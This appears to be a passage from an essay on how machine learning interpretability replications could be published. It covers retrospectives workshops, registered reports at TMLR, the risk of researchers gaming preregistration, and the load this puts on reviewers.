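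In 2020, ICML and NeurIPS hosted Machine Learning Retrospectives workshops, which invited researchers to correct mistakes in their own earlier papers. They also took submissions about conflicting claims in related papers, which would include the dispute over group operations. An interpretability workshop could reserve a session for such work. Getting a whole workshop on replications accepted would be harder, since NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and its reviewers considered originality and novelty, among other qualities. The usual objection to workshops is that employers give their papers little credit, so they are most useful for getting comments on a replication before submitting it to TMLR.

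Registered reports deal most directly with reviewers' preference for surprising results. Authors submit their question and method before running the experiment. If reviewers decide the study is worth doing and the plan is good, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Psychologists have used this format for years. Machine learning researchers have experimented with it, and TMLR presented its plans at a NeurIPS workshop on pre-registration in 2021. But none of the main machine learning venues offers registered reports as a regular option.

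A team could register a plan to look for the names circuit in fifty models, specifying the sentences, the patching rule and a threshold: the circuit counts as present if the matching heads recover at least 60% of the score difference. Reviewers could object that the plan was too narrow or the threshold arbitrary while the team could still change it, but they could not object afterwards that the answer was obvious. Authors would also have less reason to leave dull confirmations unpublished.

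Much interpretability research is exploratory. A researcher looking for a circuit has to choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last, so registering a plan in advance would get in the way. Registration suits replications much better because the claim and most of the method already exist.

Cheating on preregistration is harder to rule out than in psychology, where recruiting hundreds of participants takes months. A patching experiment on GPT-2 small may take an afternoon, so a team could run it secretly and then register a plan it knows will work. One remedy is to register tests on models that do not exist yet, such as the reruns Second Look Research hopes to do for each major new model.

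Reviewers would have to read a plan and later a finished paper, which seems like extra work when reviewers are scarce. TMLR's editors often complained in 2024 that responsive reviewers were hard to find. The journal received about 150 submissions a month and assigns at least three reviewers to each. If 2% of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 were follow-up studies and went to TMLR instead, TMLR's annual submissions would rise by about a quarter.

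Reviewers already do much of that work elsewhere, however. A replication that two conferences reject and a third accepts takes about twelve reviews, and each new group of reviewers starts from the beginning. With a registered report, the same three reviewers could approve the plan and later check that the team had followed it, for a total of six reviews. This saving depends on reviewers agreeing to stay with a project for several months, which a journal with permanent editors can arrange more easily than a conference that appoints new reviewers every year.
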